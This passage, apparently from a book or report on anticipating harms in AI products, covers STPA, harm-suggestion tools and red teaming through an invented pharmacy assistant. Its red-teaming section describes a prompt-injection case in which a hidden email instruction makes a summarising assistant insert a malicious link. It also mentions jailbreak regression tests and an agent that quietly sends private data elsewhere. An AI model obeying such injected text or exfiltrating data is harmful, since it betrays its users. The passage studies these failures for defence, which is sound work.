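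The rewritten requirements specify visibility limits, numerical thresholds for delay and confidence, and how strongly the car must brake when its confidence is low. An engineer can write a test for each of these, which was hard to do for the original requirement, "detect pedestrians".

The figures show that the repairs worked in the simulator, but not that obstacle analysis was needed to find them. A team that had only watched the car hit simulated children would probably have thought of adding pictures of children. Bennaceur and her co-authors acknowledge that their results don't isolate the framework's effect and that they didn't compare it with any other way of handling requirements. No outside stakeholders took part, failures were grouped mostly by hand, and the fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian.

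Allowing engineers to revise *D* also carries a risk. When the car fails in fog, they may improve the car or declare that it is not for use in fog. The second is sometimes the right answer, but a team can stop nearly any failure from counting by narrowing the conditions of use. The pharmacy might be tempted to do this by stating in its terms of service that the assistant is for adults shopping for themselves. The request from the mother with the feverish child would then count as user error, but she would still be using the app to ask for something for a fever, because a limit on use works as a guardrail only if something in the product enforces it.

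### How STPA works

Obstacle analysis leaves the analyst to decide which goals to examine and where to look for trouble, while STPA gives more direction. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, after engineers had found that analysing components one at a time missed many accidents in systems with software. In her account, accidents happen when a system is inadequately controlled, which is possible even if every part works as its designer intended. She and John Thomas turned the theory into a procedure, and their *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the standard introduction to it.

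Analysts can use the four-step procedure in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2019) to anticipate causes of hazards, including flawed assumptions and missing or incorrect requirements. This makes the procedure directly relevant to missing guardrails.

**Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is something that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the pharmacy, one loss is that a customer comes to physical harm. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, place it between a safe state and a loss state, since nothing bad has yet happened. Two hazards will do for the assistant:

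- H1: a person is taking, or about to take, a medicine in a way that is unsafe for them.
- H2: a person who needs a medicine urgently is going without it.

A team has a better chance of intervening during a hazard than during a loss, because a hazard can last for days or weeks. The man with the cold enters state H1 when he accepts the recommendation, while his liver is still healthy.

**Control structure.** Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The beginners' practice session in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) has participants look for a controller, the process it controls, the *control actions* it can take, and the *feedback* it receives about what is happening. The chain's chief pharmacist is at the top of the pharmacy's diagram. She sets rules for the assistant and hears about complaints. The assistant is below her. Its control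 action is "recommend product", and its feedback is the customer's messages and the account's purchase history. The customer is at the bottom and decides what to buy and swallow.

Treating the app's recommendation as a control action is prudent, even though the customer can ignore it, because a customer who is ill and trusts the app may well follow it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, met the same difficulty with a system that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. The system was nominally a decision aid, but where a hospital required doctors to use it, it constrained what they did, so the researchers treated it as a controller. They advise analysts to let a component's role depend on the context.

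An **unsafe control action** is a command or decision that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst considers the same four possibilities for every control action in the diagram. The answers for "recommend product" might look like this.

| Possibility | Context in which it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A customer asks for the morning-after pill late at night. The app's warehouse has run out, so the assistant recommends nothing, although a branch nearby has the pill and it works less well with every hour that passes. | H2 |
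| Given and harmful | The assistant recommends ibuprofen to a customer with a stomach ulcer. | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant recommends an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, and only then asks whether the customer is about to drive. She has already paid and closed the app. | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The assistant recommends codeine tablets each time the customer's packet runs out, for months, although the packet limits use to three days because of the risk of addiction. | H1 |

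A team that brainstorms about dangerous recommendations will probably think of something like the ibuprofen. The morning-after pill is easier to miss because the assistant does nothing, in keeping with the first requirement, to recommend only items in stock. Slides published by USENIX (2025), an association for computing professionals, give a similar example from Google, in which a map failed to mark a road as closed.

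The codeine problem is even harder to find by testing, because each recommendation and each conversation is harmless on its own. A tester who starts a new conversation for every test will never see the problem, no matter how many tests she runs.

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst finally works out how each unsafe control action could come about. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article that USENIX published, distinguish four types of scenario. The controller may behave wrongly, it may receive wrong feedback or none, its action may never arrive, or the controlled process may itself behave wrongly. For the codeine tablets, these give the pharmacy four explanations to investigate:

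- The assistant sees the earlier purchases and takes them as a sign that the customer likes the product.
- It doesn't see them, because she bought some packets at a branch and the purchase history covers only the app.
- It advises her to talk to a pharmacist, but the app shows the "buy again" button first and hides the advice below it.
- She reads the advice and buys the tablets anyway.

The explanations need different fixes. Better instructions to the model would help with the first but would not fix a purchase history that leaves out branch purchases. Once the team knows which explanations are possible, it can write requirements, such as that the assistant must not recommend codeine tablets to anyone who has bought them in the past month, at a branch or in the app.

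This requirement has the assistant use more of the purchase history, which conflicts with the guardrail for the couple who share an account. There, the team wanted it to use less, to protect the woman with the pregnancy test. A refusal can also reveal a secret, if the assistant tells a husband that "you" bought codeine last week when his wife did. The team might let the assistant use the history to withhold a product but never to suggest one, and word the refusal so that it mentions only the three-day limit. An analyst using only one of the methods could have missed the conflict.

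### Google's experience

The best-known evidence for STPA in ordinary software comes from Google, which uses it mainly to prevent outages. In 2021, Tim Falzone and John Thomas described a pilot the company had run. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

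Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an outage at Google, which gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In STPA's terms, "reduce quota" is a control action, and it is unsafe when the new quota is smaller than what the service needs. Engineers had focused heavily on the program that made the adjustment and less on the feedback, a complicated calculation of how much each service was using. In 2021 that calculation gave too low a figure for a critical service, so the program worked out a much smaller quota for it.

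The designers had foreseen that a quota might be wrong, so the system delayed each reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in. This guardrail depended on a human check, but the system had no way to notify anyone of the pending change. It stayed in a hazardous state for weeks until the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage. The same omission would be easy to make in the pharmacy, for example if the assistant put worrying conversations in a review folder that no pharmacist had been told to open.

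Because the case was analysed in hindsight, it is weak evidence that the method can predict failures. The same doubt applies to the pilot's four incidents, since "would likely have prevented" is a judgement about what engineers would have noticed and then done. Falzone and Treynor Sloss make a stronger claim, reporting that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. But they don't estimate how many of these would ever have occurred, or how many an ordinary design review would have caught. All of the accounts come from people who use or teach the method, and they concern service outages rather than harm to customers.

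### Three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on products more like the pharmacy's. Besides the sepsis warning, which uses a linear regression, they analysed a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, and the image generators that some artists use to make storyboards for videos. Rismani, the lead author, carried out the analyses. She met two researchers monthly for eight months to study the insulin system, and she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 to study the image generators. She then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

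The researchers concluded that the four steps work for AI systems with some changes. They had to include losses that safety engineers do not usually list, such as losses of privacy, creativity and diversity. They also limited each analysis to the process of developing or using a model, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them.

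Two of their findings bear on missing guardrails. The first is that a clinician using the sepsis warning could misdiagnose the baby. An audit could find the model's accuracy acceptable and miss this hazard, because the harm occurs when a clinician trusts an imperfect alert too much or misreads it. The second is a type of loss scenario they consider specific to AI, in which an update, retraining or a new use changes what a system can do and its safeguards no longer fit. Yang and colleagues similarly found that model updates can undo behaviour that nobody had specified.

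The case studies are good evidence that the method can be used on such systems, but weak evidence that it finds more than other methods would. The published comparison is informal, and no second team analysed the same three systems with another method. Nobody tracked which of the hazards later occurred, and none of the studies included an experiment comparable to the torpedo experiment on premortems.

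### What the method costs

STPA takes longer than an afternoon's premortem. Falzone and Treynor Sloss put the effort at "engineer-weeks" for each of Google's complex systems and call that relatively little. Newcomers also need training and practice with a qualified instructor, according to Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024). Google's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that the company's training began in 2021 with a class of 40 and that Google later decided to develop its own course. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes how the company is adapting the pure form of the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

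A small product needs much less work. The guideline that Rismani and colleagues wrote for AI developers recommends starting with a simple diagram of four or five control actions. Asking four questions about each action gives 16 to 20 cells to fill. The guideline expects at least two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, so if every cell yields one such action, the team ends up with 32 to 100 scenarios, at least as many as the risks an average premortem at Savannah River produced. An STPA scenario is more useful than a risk listed on a whiteboard, because the analyst has already traced it to a particular decision and loss. But somebody has to read them all and decide which matter, and the guideline doesn't cover turning scenarios into requirements.

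For the pharmacy, a reasonable plan would be to hold the premortem first and then fully analyse only the few control actions that could injure somebody, such as "recommend product". Analysing "show the customer rating" can probably wait.

### What an empty cell reveals

The most serious doubt about STPA is that analysts can examine only the control actions in their diagram, and they choose what to draw. Rismani and colleagues accept that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and that analysts who are free to include social factors are also free to leave them out. They add that some human relationships, including collaboration and social influence, are hard to describe as control and feedback. In the couple who share an account, for example, one partner may have considerable power over the other, but neither takes an action that an engineer would naturally draw as an arrow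 from the assistant.

They reply that explicit steps make omissions visible and open to challenge, even though they can't force anyone to be thorough. An example in the guideline covers COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One of the actions it lists is the judge entering data, and the column for doing this too early or too late is marked "Not applicable". A reader can dispute that, because if the judge enters a defendant's record a week before another court overturns one of his convictions, the prediction will rest on a crime he is no longer guilty of. In an ordinary brainstorm, nobody would have recorded that the group hadn't thought about timing, so the reader would have had nothing to dispute.

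The reply works for the cells, but less well for their contents. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that there are only four possible types of unsafe control action, and that STPA offers a comprehensive way to find all of the scenarios. Even if there are only four types, an analyst may not have found every example of each. The "given and harmful" cell looks complete once it holds one example, though it covers the ibuprofen, the aspirin, the paracetamol sachets and every other medicine that could hurt some customer in some circumstances.

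An action missing from the diagram is even harder to notice. If the pharmacy's analyst draws the assistant, the customer and the chief pharmacist but forgets the branch staff, the table has no row for taking recalled goods off sale, so no empty cell prompts anyone to ask about the cough syrup. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with deliberately different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. That would probably help, so the pharmacy should invite the branch manager to this exercise too.

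## Tools that suggest harms to developers

A developer trying out a product idea often can't invite someone who knows the setting, such as a branch manager, to point out possible harms. Researchers have built software that suggests harms to these developers while the product is still a description or a draft prompt. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for "responsible AI", describes many checklists and templates for the same purpose. The newer software adds examples specific to the product.

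Those examples come from three sources. A language model can write scenarios about the product, a database can provide records of failures that happened elsewhere, and people the product may affect can say what they expect to go wrong. Most of the tools use more than one source.

### Scenarios from a language model

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that works from a short description of a product. A language model lists the people and organisations the product could affect, including indirect ones such as a job applicant's family, and the user lists ways the AI could misbehave. The tool, AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), arranges these in an *ethical matrix*, a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of misbehaviour. It then writes a short scenario, or *vignette*, for every cell. Each vignette puts the reader in that stakeholder's place and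 stops after "you may be harmed because", so that a person or a language model can finish it.

The invented pharmacy could apply this to one decision: whether the assistant should send a customer to a pharmacist. Three rows of its matrix might look like this.

| Stakeholder | The assistant refers a customer needlessly | The assistant fails to refer a customer who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | She makes a trip to ask about sticking plasters, and ignores the next referral. | She treats the chest pain of a heart attack as indigestion. |
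| Branch pharmacist | She answers questions about plasters all morning and hurries the prescriptions. | She has to explain advice that she never saw. |
| Man collecting his insulin | He gives up on the queue and goes home without it. | Nothing obvious. |

Most engineers would think of the heart attack. The man collecting his insulin is easier to overlook because he has never used the assistant, and the needless referrals that lengthen his queue look like sensible caution. None of the six requirements limits these referrals. The team could close this gap by letting a pharmacist answer simple questions in the app.

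Buçinca and her co-authors tried AHA! on five hypothetical systems that make yes-or-no decisions in hiring, lending, content moderation, workplace message monitoring and disease diagnosis. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers completed the vignettes, producing 4,113 examples. The researchers judged only 7% not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense. This is a low bar because each vignette presupposes that somebody suffers harm, so almost any sensible ending will pass, including one that describes something very unlikely.

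People and GPT-3 gave more examples of harmful portrayals of social groups when a moderation system missed toxic content, and more examples of lost jobs and opportunities when it flagged innocent content. Repeated errors did not produce a significantly different mix of harms from single errors. The researchers suggest that their wording may have been too subtle, since some vignettes marked the difference only by changing "a post" to "posts". The pharmacy would need vignettes that make the repetition clearer, because its codeine problem arises only when the assistant repeats a recommendation.

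The developer of a product built on a general-purpose language model may not know what people will use the product for. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a plug-in for the software in which developers write prompts. The plug-in uses a language model to summarise the prompt and suggest uses for the product, then the people each use affects, then the harms they might suffer. The suggestions form a tree that the developer can edit. If the pharmacy's developer adds "a carer orders for a care home", the model can generate a new branch about the residents. The developer can also delete suggestions that seem irrelevant. This saves reading time, but it also lets a developer remove a harm with one click because they dislike it.

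### Judgements from people

In AHA!, GPT-3 and a crowd of people completed the same vignettes. They produced about the same number of distinct kinds of harm for each stakeholder, and together they produced more. In the diagnosis scenario, the crowd averaged 8.2 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 averaged 7.7, and the two combined averaged 11.0.

Buçinca and colleagues take the wider range of harms in the combined set as a reason to combine answers from the crowd and GPT-3. But the combined set also had about six answers per vignette instead of three, and more answers tend to bring more kinds of harm whoever writes them. A comparison with six answers from GPT-3 alone would have been fairer. The better reason to combine them is that, overall, the crowd gave more examples of legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 gave more about poor service and lost opportunities.

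A team can't tell from a list of harms which of its decisions to change. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) therefore asked people to connect harms with five *biases*, which are distortions that enter at different stages of a system's life. The data may leave out some groups (representation bias), or the developers may use a poor stand-in for what they want to know (measurement bias). The model's design may serve some groups worse than others (algorithmic bias), the test cases may not represent the real users (evaluation bias), or somebody may use the system in a setting it was not designed for (deployment bias). The pharmacy's assistant shows measurement bias when it treats the account holder's age as the patient's.

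The researchers crossed the five biases with four stakeholder roles in each of two fields, diagnosis and hiring, to make 40 vignettes. Each of 251 students read two vignettes and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 answer, and pooled its choices with the students'. When an overly simple model misjudged patients, 80% of the responses included diminished health and well-being. When a company tested its hiring system on unrepresentative applicants, 72% included a lost opportunity for the applicant. Because each harm is linked to a bias, a team can trace it to a choice about data, design or testing while it can still change that choice.

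These are perceived links, however, and they don't show that a bias causes a harm. Many are also weak. The researchers tested whether the choice of harm depended on the bias in each of the eight combinations of field and role. The evidence was strong only for marginalised groups of patients (*p* = 0.001), and four other combinations passed a lenient threshold of 0.10. The fixed list is also less useful to a team looking for omissions, because the students could select known harms but could not add others.

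Neither study drew mainly on affected people. Tantalaki and her co-authors recruited mostly computing students, gave them a one-hour lecture, and asked them to answer for patients, developers and hospitals. Some had presumably been patients, but the researchers accept that answering for others can't replace first-hand knowledge of each role. In the AHA! study, only 15% of the crowd workers who answered the question believed that an AI system had ever adversely affected them. The pharmacy could recruit affected people cheaply, since customers who take several medicines, or who shop for elderly parents, already visit its branches.

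### Records of past incidents

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harms and near misses involving AI. It held more than 3,000 reports when Wang and colleagues used it. A similar repository, AIAAIC, records incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Developers will find a real incident harder to dismiss as far-fetched than a generated scenario, but it is difficult to find the few reports that matter to a new product.

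Farsight finds incident reports similar to the developer's prompt. A language model converts the prompt and every report into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar content. Farsight then shows up to 30 of the closest reports and a warning symbol showing how many are remotely or moderately relevant.

This can go wrong, as in Wang's own illustration of a teacher who writes a prompt for software that gives feedback on pupils' essays. Farsight finds reports about AI in education, but they are mainly about pupils who cheat, whereas her software would do a teacher's marking. She learns from the language model's suggestions that pupils may miss out on feedback suited to them personally, which is a more relevant harm.

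Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built *RiskLens* to match products with incidents on more than wording. They gathered 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. GPT-4o labels each product and incident with eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use, the target users and the scale of operation. To rank an incident, RiskLens adds up the weights of the features the incident and product share, a weighted measure of how similar their descriptions are, and a constant. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The developer sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a generated account of how something similar might happen to the new product.

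The researchers compared RiskLens's ranking with one based on text similarity alone, using 50 products that were not in RiskLens's training data. A judge preferred the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. For an email-marketing tool, RiskLens returned a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The text-similarity ranking returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. On 150 products from the following 20 months, the RiskLens incident was preferred in 85.3% of comparisons, although the share of autonomous agents among the products had risen from 1% to 18%.

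The judge was GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training labels by rating 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance. The researchers set the weights in RiskLens's formula to reproduce those ratings, while the rival ranking had received no such training. A high win rate could simply mean that RiskLens had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings.

The researchers partly addressed this with a human check. One author judged 50 of the pairs with the same scoring guide, and a second author verified the judgements. GPT-4o's judgements matched theirs on 86% of the pairs (a kappa of 0.71, which corrects for chance agreement). If the same rate of disagreement held for all 246 comparisons, and GPT-4o had wrongly favoured RiskLens in every disagreement, RiskLens would still have won about 72%. So GPT-4o's peculiarities probably don't explain the whole advantage. But both human judges had an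 interest in the result, and agreement about which of two incidents looks more relevant doesn't show that either would help a team find a missing guardrail.

### Whether developers find more harms

Developers who rely on a tool could end up thinking less for themselves. Wang and colleagues tested whether using Farsight would instead help people find more harms on their own afterward. In their earlier design study, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI normally thought about harms while writing prompts.

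The main study had 42 participants from Google, who first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a classifier of toxic text with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version without the editable tree, or a document that combined existing guidance on harms. Fourteen participants used each aid. Finally, they all listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

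| Aid | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight without the tree | +3.00 |
| Existing guidance | −0.14 |

The version without the tree did at least as well, so editing the suggestions does not seem to explain the gain. Reading a few concrete examples may be enough to produce it. But the last task came soon after the second and also concerned a summariser, so the study doesn't show whether the habit lasts or extends to very different products.

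Seven raters, who did not know which aid each participant had used, scored the harms for likelihood and severity. The average scores did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that participants found more of the harms worth finding, because padding the list with trivial or far-fetched ones should have lowered the averages. But the raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance (kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the scores may be too noisy to reveal a real decline.

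The RiskLens study is weaker evidence of improvement. Its 21 participants were graduate students and researchers with experience of AI. They drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. One said their first judgement had been a gut feeling, and the incident reports had made it easier to defend. But the study had no control group, and people who have spent an hour or more on a plan may well think it has improved. The participants also grew more confident, which is good only if their plans were better.

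Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine people who work on responsible AI. The interviewees said AHA! helped them discover harms they believed they would not have thought of, but warned that it could replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. They disagreed about whether a team should see the suggestions first or use them to check a list of its own. Writing its own list first at least gives a team a record of what it thought before the software influenced it.

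### Familiar harms

The tools are meant to help developers think of harms they would otherwise miss, but their suggestions come from what people have already recorded or written about. An incident enters a database only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. The paracetamol overdose might never appear in one, because the man's doctors would probably record it as accidental without asking who had recommended the sachets.

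Farsight's warning symbol is easy to misread. It shows how closely a prompt resembles past incidents. Wang and colleagues use this similarity as a stand-in for risk, so a dangerous product that resembles nothing in the incident database would trigger no warning.

Generated lists have a similar bias. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that a model's suggestions reflect the biases of its training data. Tool designers can narrow the suggestions further by fixing the categories in advance. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), the prompt requires GPT-4.1 to place every risk in one of six categories, such as misinformation or malicious use. The overdose fits neither of these well, since everything the assistant said about the sachets was true and nobody meant any harm. It could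 go under "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", but that heading is unlikely to make anyone think of paracetamol. The tool also searches the live web for related incidents, which helps with recent cases but not with unreported ones.

A well-known harm can still be new to the team, though. Pharmacists have long warned about taking two products that contain paracetamol, so a current language model would probably suggest that danger to an engineer who had never considered it. But only the chain's staff could tell the model that the recalled bottles of cough syrup still count as stock.

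We don't know how much the familiar suggestions displace the others. Unlike the torpedo experiment on premortems, none of these four evaluations compared a tool's suggestions with the failures products later had.

### A failure from another field

The best reply to this criticism is that a team can learn about a new product from an old failure if the new product could fail in the same way. For a digital wallet, RiskLens recommended an incident at Character AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Users there had been able to see other people's private conversations and account information. Like Character AI, the wallet stores private records for many customers and must keep each customer's records hidden from the others.

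The invented pharmacy must do the same. The obvious harm from mixing up customers' records is that a stranger could read someone's questions about an embarrassing rash, but the assistant could also give dangerous advice, because it reads the records too. Suppose it saves what customers say about their health so they don't have to repeat themselves. A woman told it last month that she takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. She now asks for something for a sore knee, and the app loads another customer's record by mistake. The assistant finds no warfarin in the record and recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin.

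In the original incident the failure exposed private information, but here it could put somebody in hospital. It also defeats the assistant's check for dangerous combinations, which otherwise works. Asking the woman to confirm her saved details would catch the error, but it would also show her a stranger's medical history. A safer guardrail is for the assistant to ask her, whenever the answer matters, which medicines she takes.

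RiskLens doesn't make such matches easy to find. Its training labels were based on six ratings, including whether the product and the incident belonged to the same field. After the user study, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including the failure mechanism, and retrained the formula. A shared mechanism now adds 0.356 to the total before the final conversion, while a shared field of use adds 0.823 and a shared category of harm adds 0.561. The leak would get neither of the larger amounts if the labels put chat entertainment and pharmacy in different fields, and exposure and bleeding in different categories of harm.

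The researchers say that people still have to judge whether the conditions behind an incident exist in the new product. For the pharmacy, the team would ask the engineers how the app links a saved conversation to an account. If the engineers say a mix-up is impossible, the team can check once the app runs by signing in as two customers at the same time.

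## Red teaming a working product

Signing in as two customers at once is a small example of red teaming. Engineers may say a mix-up is impossible because they designed the app to prevent it, but the test shows whether the app behaves as designed. Red teaming requires a working product, whereas a team can hold a premortem or fill in an STPA table from only a description of one.

Red teams therefore tend to start late. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Most of the practitioners thought red teaming worked best before release but after the other assessments. One explained that the product's use and context are known by then. However, changes at that stage take more work than they would have when the product was only a design.

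*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful account of how a company does this work. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Its members wrote the paper and chose five cases to illustrate their advice. The paper is a good guide to how such a team works, but it can't show how often the team finds something or how much the team misses.

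### Microsoft's scheme

The team breaks down each operation into the same components. Its own example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails.

| Component | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attempt, and the methods used at each stage | He sends an email with an instruction to the assistant hidden in it |
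| Weakness | The flaw that lets the attempt succeed | The model struggles to tell its own instructions from the text it is reading |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The summary contains a malicious link, and the user clicks on it |

The scammer's method is a *prompt injection*, text from an outside source that a language model treats as an instruction. The testers also write down the steps to reproduce the failure, because the red team only identifies risks and the people who work on the product have to fix them.

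The scheme doesn't assume that the actor is hostile, although its vocabulary comes from computer security and "tactics" is an odd word for a grieving person's request for comfort from a chatbot. Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

### Starting from the harm

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from it when planning a test. Testers decide what harm they are worried about, then work backwards to how it could happen. This makes them more likely to find something that matters outside the test. A tester who starts with a favourite technique mostly learns whether it works. For example, he might get the pharmacy's assistant to swear, which would break the sixth requirement but harm no one.

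To choose the impacts, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read a particular encoding can't follow instructions written in it, so there is little point in testing for that. More capable models can have more weaknesses. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make it easier for a user to override their safety training. The setting matters as much, because the same model could do far more damage summarising patients' records in a hospital than helping people write stories.

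The invented pharmacy's red team picks a harm that its pharmacist worries about, in which a customer with high blood pressure takes a decongestant. Some decongestants raise blood pressure further. Working backwards, the team finds three ways it could happen:

- The customer mentions her blood pressure, and the assistant recommends a decongestant anyway.
- She doesn't mention it, and the assistant doesn't ask.
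- The assistant recommends something safe, but she receives something else.

A tester posing as a customer tells the assistant that she has high blood pressure and a blocked nose. It recommends a saltwater spray and advises her to avoid decongestant tablets. The pharmacist reads the answer and can't improve on it. The tester then orders the spray and waits for the parcel.

The parcel arrives with a box of "sinus relief" tablets and a slip that reads "We've chosen a similar item for you." The spray had sold out an hour after she ordered it. The chain's ordering program, which is years older than the assistant, replaces any sold-out item with the closest match in its category. The tablets are a decongestant, but the word appears only in small print on the back of the box.

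The spray was in stock when the assistant recommended it, so the first requirement was met. The ordering program had no access to the conversation and no record of the customer's blood pressure. The team could fix this by switching off substitutions for medicines, or by having a pharmacist approve each one. An STPA analyst could have found the problem on paper, but only if she had thought to include the ordering program in her diagram.

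### Why the model alone is not enough

Someone who tested only the language model would have found nothing wrong with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give two reasons for testing the whole product. An attack that works on the model alone may fail in the product because another component blocks it, in which case the team would be reporting a problem that customers don't have. Tests of the model alone will also probably miss weaknesses in the surrounding software, such as databases and filters.

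The difference grows when a system can act as well as talk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while it sends private data elsewhere. A test of the agent's actions would catch this, but a test of its text would not. The paper advises testers to begin by comparing what an agent can do with what its makers have declared, including any tools they forgot to list.

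For the same reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every step an agent takes during a test, including its use of tools and memory, and reviewing those steps along with the final answer. But even a complete record of the pharmacy assistant's steps would not have shown the substituted tablets. The substitution happened in another program after the conversation, so someone had to open the parcel to find it.

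### Three of Microsoft's cases

In one operation, Microsoft's testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing people in distress. One character had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice, and a third said he intended to harm himself. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. The guidelines describe the scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible harms by severity. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would be a poor guardrail here, because a person in distress needs a good answer and a refusal could make things worse.

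In another operation, testers looked for gender bias in a program that generates images from text. They wrote prompts that left people's gender open, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They needed the repetition because the bias exists only in the proportions. There is nothing wrong with a single picture of a female secretary and a male boss, so a guardrail that checks each picture separately can't catch the bias.

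Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but don't give the totals or report how often the chatbots responded badly to distressed users. These two cases therefore show how to look for failures but not how common they were.

The last case involved a flaw in conventional software rather than in a model's behaviour. An application that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. That version had a well-known type of security flaw that could have let someone access internal parts of the system by uploading a specially made file. The product's engineers updated the program and isolated it from the network. A team that tested only the application's AI would have missed the flaw.

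Only the video flaw needs an attacker. The distressed user is looking for help, and the person who asks for a picture of an office just wants the picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone works to get it, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

Red teamers who are used to trying elaborate tricks may miss failures that ordinary requests cause. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teamers act like adversarial users, not normal ones. Another disliked the term "red teaming" for tests of content because it casts a company's own users as the adversary. In 2023, a competition called Adversarial Nibbler asked people to find innocent-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images. They found prompts about the beach that produced nudity.

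### Red teaming and benchmarks

A company can use a benchmark to compare two models or to see whether an update has made one worse. But benchmark writers can only include harms they already know about, which Bullwinkel and colleagues give as the main reason benchmarks can't replace red teaming. When they suspected that new models had become more persuasive, they built a mock telephone scam from a model and some speech software to see whether it could work. Existing datasets did not cover this kind of harm well.

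Red teaming results are also hard to compare. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes manual testing as able to uncover serious failures, but difficult to reproduce and limited to a small part of the possible prompts. If one team finds 12 problems in one product and a second team finds 30 in another, the second product may be worse, or the second team may be better at finding problems.

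A team can turn a finding into a benchmark, as the invented pharmacy could with the parcel. The testers write 200 orders, each from a customer who has told the assistant about a medical condition, and make one item in each order sell out before packing. An order fails if anything in the parcel is unsafe for that customer. The team can then compare the old ordering program with the repaired one and rerun the same orders after every update.

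In the earlier notation, a requirement that was only in *N*, the set the product needs to be safe, is now also in *R*, the set the team has written down. The 200 orders will show whether this problem comes back, but they won't help anyone find the next one. As they become routine, the team may start to treat a good score as proof that deliveries are safe.

Developers of large models also reuse their findings. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, describes testing the model against *jailbreaks* (ways of getting round a model's safety training) found in earlier rounds. Such *regression tests* check that an old failure has not returned.

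### Who should take part

Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that red teaming needs three kinds of expertise. AI experts know how models are built and where they tend to fail. Domain experts know the field in which people will use the product. People with cultural expertise have lived in a particular community and know what would offend or harm people there.

The interviewees disagreed about how much each kind of tester is worth. One was annoyed that companies recruit people with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. Another pointed out that the real danger in a medical system is wrong advice, which he would not recognise. Both complaints seem fair. A security specialist would know how to investigate the pharmacy's ordering program but might see nothing wrong with a box of sinus tablets.

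Domain experts are hard to replace as judges of a model's answers. Microsoft's team used them in several operations because neither the testers nor a language model could assess the content. Choosing them well takes work. Twelve American clinicians helped design *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of how safely chatbots talk to adolescents about mental health. Seven of them came from an open advertisement that drew more than 100 applications. The researchers interviewed 19 applicants and chose the seven after a paid trial in which candidates wrote scenarios and reviewed each other's.

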